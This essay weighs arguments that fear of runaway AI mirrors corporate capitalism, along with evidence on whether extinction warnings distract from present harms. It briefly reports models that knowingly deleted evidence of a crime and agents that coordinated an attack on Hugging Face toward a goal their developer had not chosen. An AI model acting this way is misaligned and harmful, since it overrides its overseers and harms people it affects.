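The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also sees capitalism in stories about runaway machines, but he thinks this is a reason to worry about capitalism. His essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which BuzzFeed published in December 2017, starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries and which covers the whole planet in strawberry fields. Chiang asked why technologists find this plausible when most people find it absurd. He answered that they already work for startups, which try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors, as the strawberry picker does.

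Chiang argued that superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could as easily imagine a kind genie or a mathematician who never stops proving theorems. He said Silicon Valley instead imagined capitalism without limits. The imaginary AI lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognize one's own condition, so it never evaluates whether its plan is a good idea. Companies lack insight too, although the people who run them presumably have it. Under capitalism, those people are not rewarded for using their insight and learn to let the market decide what is good.

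Both the AI and the companies also escape outside control. Chiang thought governments had left the internet almost entirely unregulated. He found it ironic that a society that had never managed to give Facebook or Amazon human goals was talking about giving them to AI. He worried more about the power of a few companies than about AI. Uber, for example, had persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans so that it would have more drivers.

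Chiang considered whether technology companies were spreading fear of AI to distract people from the companies' own conduct. He rejected the idea because Mark Zuckerberg, who had as much to hide as anyone, was relaxed about AI. Chiang concluded that the fears were probably sincere and that technologists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He wanted companies to develop insight and see that a larger market share does not justify everything, but he did not want to abolish capitalism.

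The argument about insight is the weakest part. In Rivasseau's experiment, most of the models that deleted evidence of a crime described it as such, so a system can recognize what it is doing and still do it. Chiang's account of companies supports the same conclusion, since he admits that the people inside them can see the harm.

### A milder version and a harsher one

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly uses the comparison without dismissing the danger from AI. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, O'Reilly (2023) follows Stross in treating companies as slow AIs, and blames their conduct partly on stock options, which give the people in charge the same goal as the company they are meant to restrain. He expects AI to inherit the goals of the companies that build it. He therefore wants developers to balance several goals and to treat profit like gas in a car, which is necessary for the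 trip but isn't its purpose. Jensen's objection to companies with many goals applies here, because it is hard to hold developers to any one goal if they can always point to another.

O'Reilly's practical proposals avoid this difficulty. He would require companies to register powerful models and to make regular, audited disclosures about them, much as public companies do about their finances. He criticized Sam Altman for suggesting that regulation should apply only to future, more powerful systems.

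James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is much harsher. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, he argues that talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate power into puzzles about imaginary machines. He calls this "neither accidental nor benign". It lets executives present themselves as humanity's guardians, who need huge investments and little regulation. Meanwhile, algorithms direct the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and badly paid content moderators suffer trauma from the material they screen.

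O'Sullivan also describes how the story could become self-fulfilling. Investors fund the future they expect, researchers follow the funding, and other ways of developing AI get none. This resembles Land's loop, except that O'Sullivan attributes it to people's choices and thinks they could choose differently.

### The replies to Chiang

The economist Joshua Gans replied in *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* that Chiang's argument undermines itself. If technologists fear AI because they have seen what companies can do, the way to calm them is to show that companies are not so powerful. Chiang instead argued that companies are out of control, which makes it more plausible that AI could be too.

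Gans also disputed Chiang's claim that Google, Facebook and Amazon escape antitrust law because they don't raise prices. He thought Google and Facebook clearly met the usual criteria for monopoly in their main markets, and that regulators' attention restrained them. Chiang had asked why Facebook didn't sell an ad-free version, and Gans answered that users would probably not pay more than the ads earned. Later events partly support both of them. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, which is free to users. The ruling supports Gans's view that antitrust law could reach such a company, and also Chiang's view that its conduct was anticompetitive. Meta began selling an ad-free version of Facebook in Europe in 2023, after European regulators restricted how it used personal data.

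Scott Alexander replies on his blog Slate Star Codex that the resemblance between companies and a dangerous AI cannot show that such an AI will never exist. He accepts that both might pursue a narrow goal and ignore everything else people value. But a fusion power plant would resemble a star, he argues, and that doesn't make fusion plants impossible.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, also distrusts attempts to explain a fear by the character of the person who has it. He describes patients who say their husbands seem to hate the children. Amateur therapists decide the patients are describing their own feelings, but sometimes the husband turns out to be abusing the children. Similarly, Hollywood celebrities who warn about global warming may behave badly, but their behavior isn't evidence about the climate.

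This reply is convincing against the inference from resemblance. Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and used AI only as a lens. That is mostly fair, though Chiang did say that the doomsayers' sincerity "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". The reply also gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous. Chiang later argued directly that AI will not rapidly improve itself, in a New Yorker essay (summarized by Olsen in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). Unlike claims about psychology, that kind of argument can bear on the size of the risk.

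### Do companies spread the fear on purpose?

The charge of distraction can mean that companies warn about AI to divert attention, that the warnings divert attention even if nobody intends it, or that present harms are more serious than the risk of catastrophe. Any of these could be true without the others.

Companies can benefit from describing AI as immensely powerful. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, claims that AI will transform society are central to companies' pitch to investors. But Alexander points out that the theory of AI risk came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Oxford's Nick Bostrom before the technology industry took it up.

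In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues add that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco, have usually played down the danger. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because warnings about cancer never made cigarettes sound more valuable.

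The AI industry's political spending is harder to reconcile with a plan to use fear of catastrophe against regulation. If AI companies and their investors welcomed that fear as a harmless diversion, they would have little reason to fund a group like Leading the Future, whose first target was a legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

### Does the fear take attention from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants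 then rated what AI might do.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February 2024) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May 2024) | +0.07 |
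| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May 2024) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly different from zero. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, came very close but did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

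This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people indifferent to present harms. But a participant can rate both dangers highly, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

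Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked at evidence on institutions after warnings about extinction became prominent in spring 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for most of these harms and for the people who campaign on them held steady or rose, though in his model more interest in extinction was associated with less interest in copyright.

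Grunewald works in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about extinction. He calls each piece of his evidence weak. His figures end in 2023, and foundations can take months to change their priorities, so the figures could miss a later shift in funding. Even though grants rose, campaigners against present harms might have received more if nobody had talked about extinction.

The record on regulation gives the charge of distraction mixed support. O'Sullivan complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest requirements on the developers of very large models. But the order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks but signed several about deepfakes. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit fits the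 charge better, since three of its four roundtables on risks concerned catastrophe. Its organizers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to the other harms.

Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to capture the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and note that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

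### Which risk is larger?

Companies' motives and newspapers' priorities cannot settle this question. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent. With eight billion people alive, that would mean an expected 400 million deaths, about twenty times the number of Americans who died from smoking in fifty years. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected number is 800. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between such figures, and the surveyed researchers have no record of predicting anything similar.

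*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues for a very low figure on the grounds that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment in AI by 2025. This is the right kind of argument, but such evidence can go out of date quickly. The agents that organized themselves to attack Hugging Face in July 2026 did not improve themselves or kill anyone, but they planned together toward a goal their developer had not chosen.

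People who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on some policies. The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since the same regulators will have to deal with both. O'Sullivan's proposals include making developers demonstrate safety before they release a system and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction also want these measures. Other measures do compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased material from training data, which could make a hiring program fairer but might do nothing to stop an AI from seeking power.
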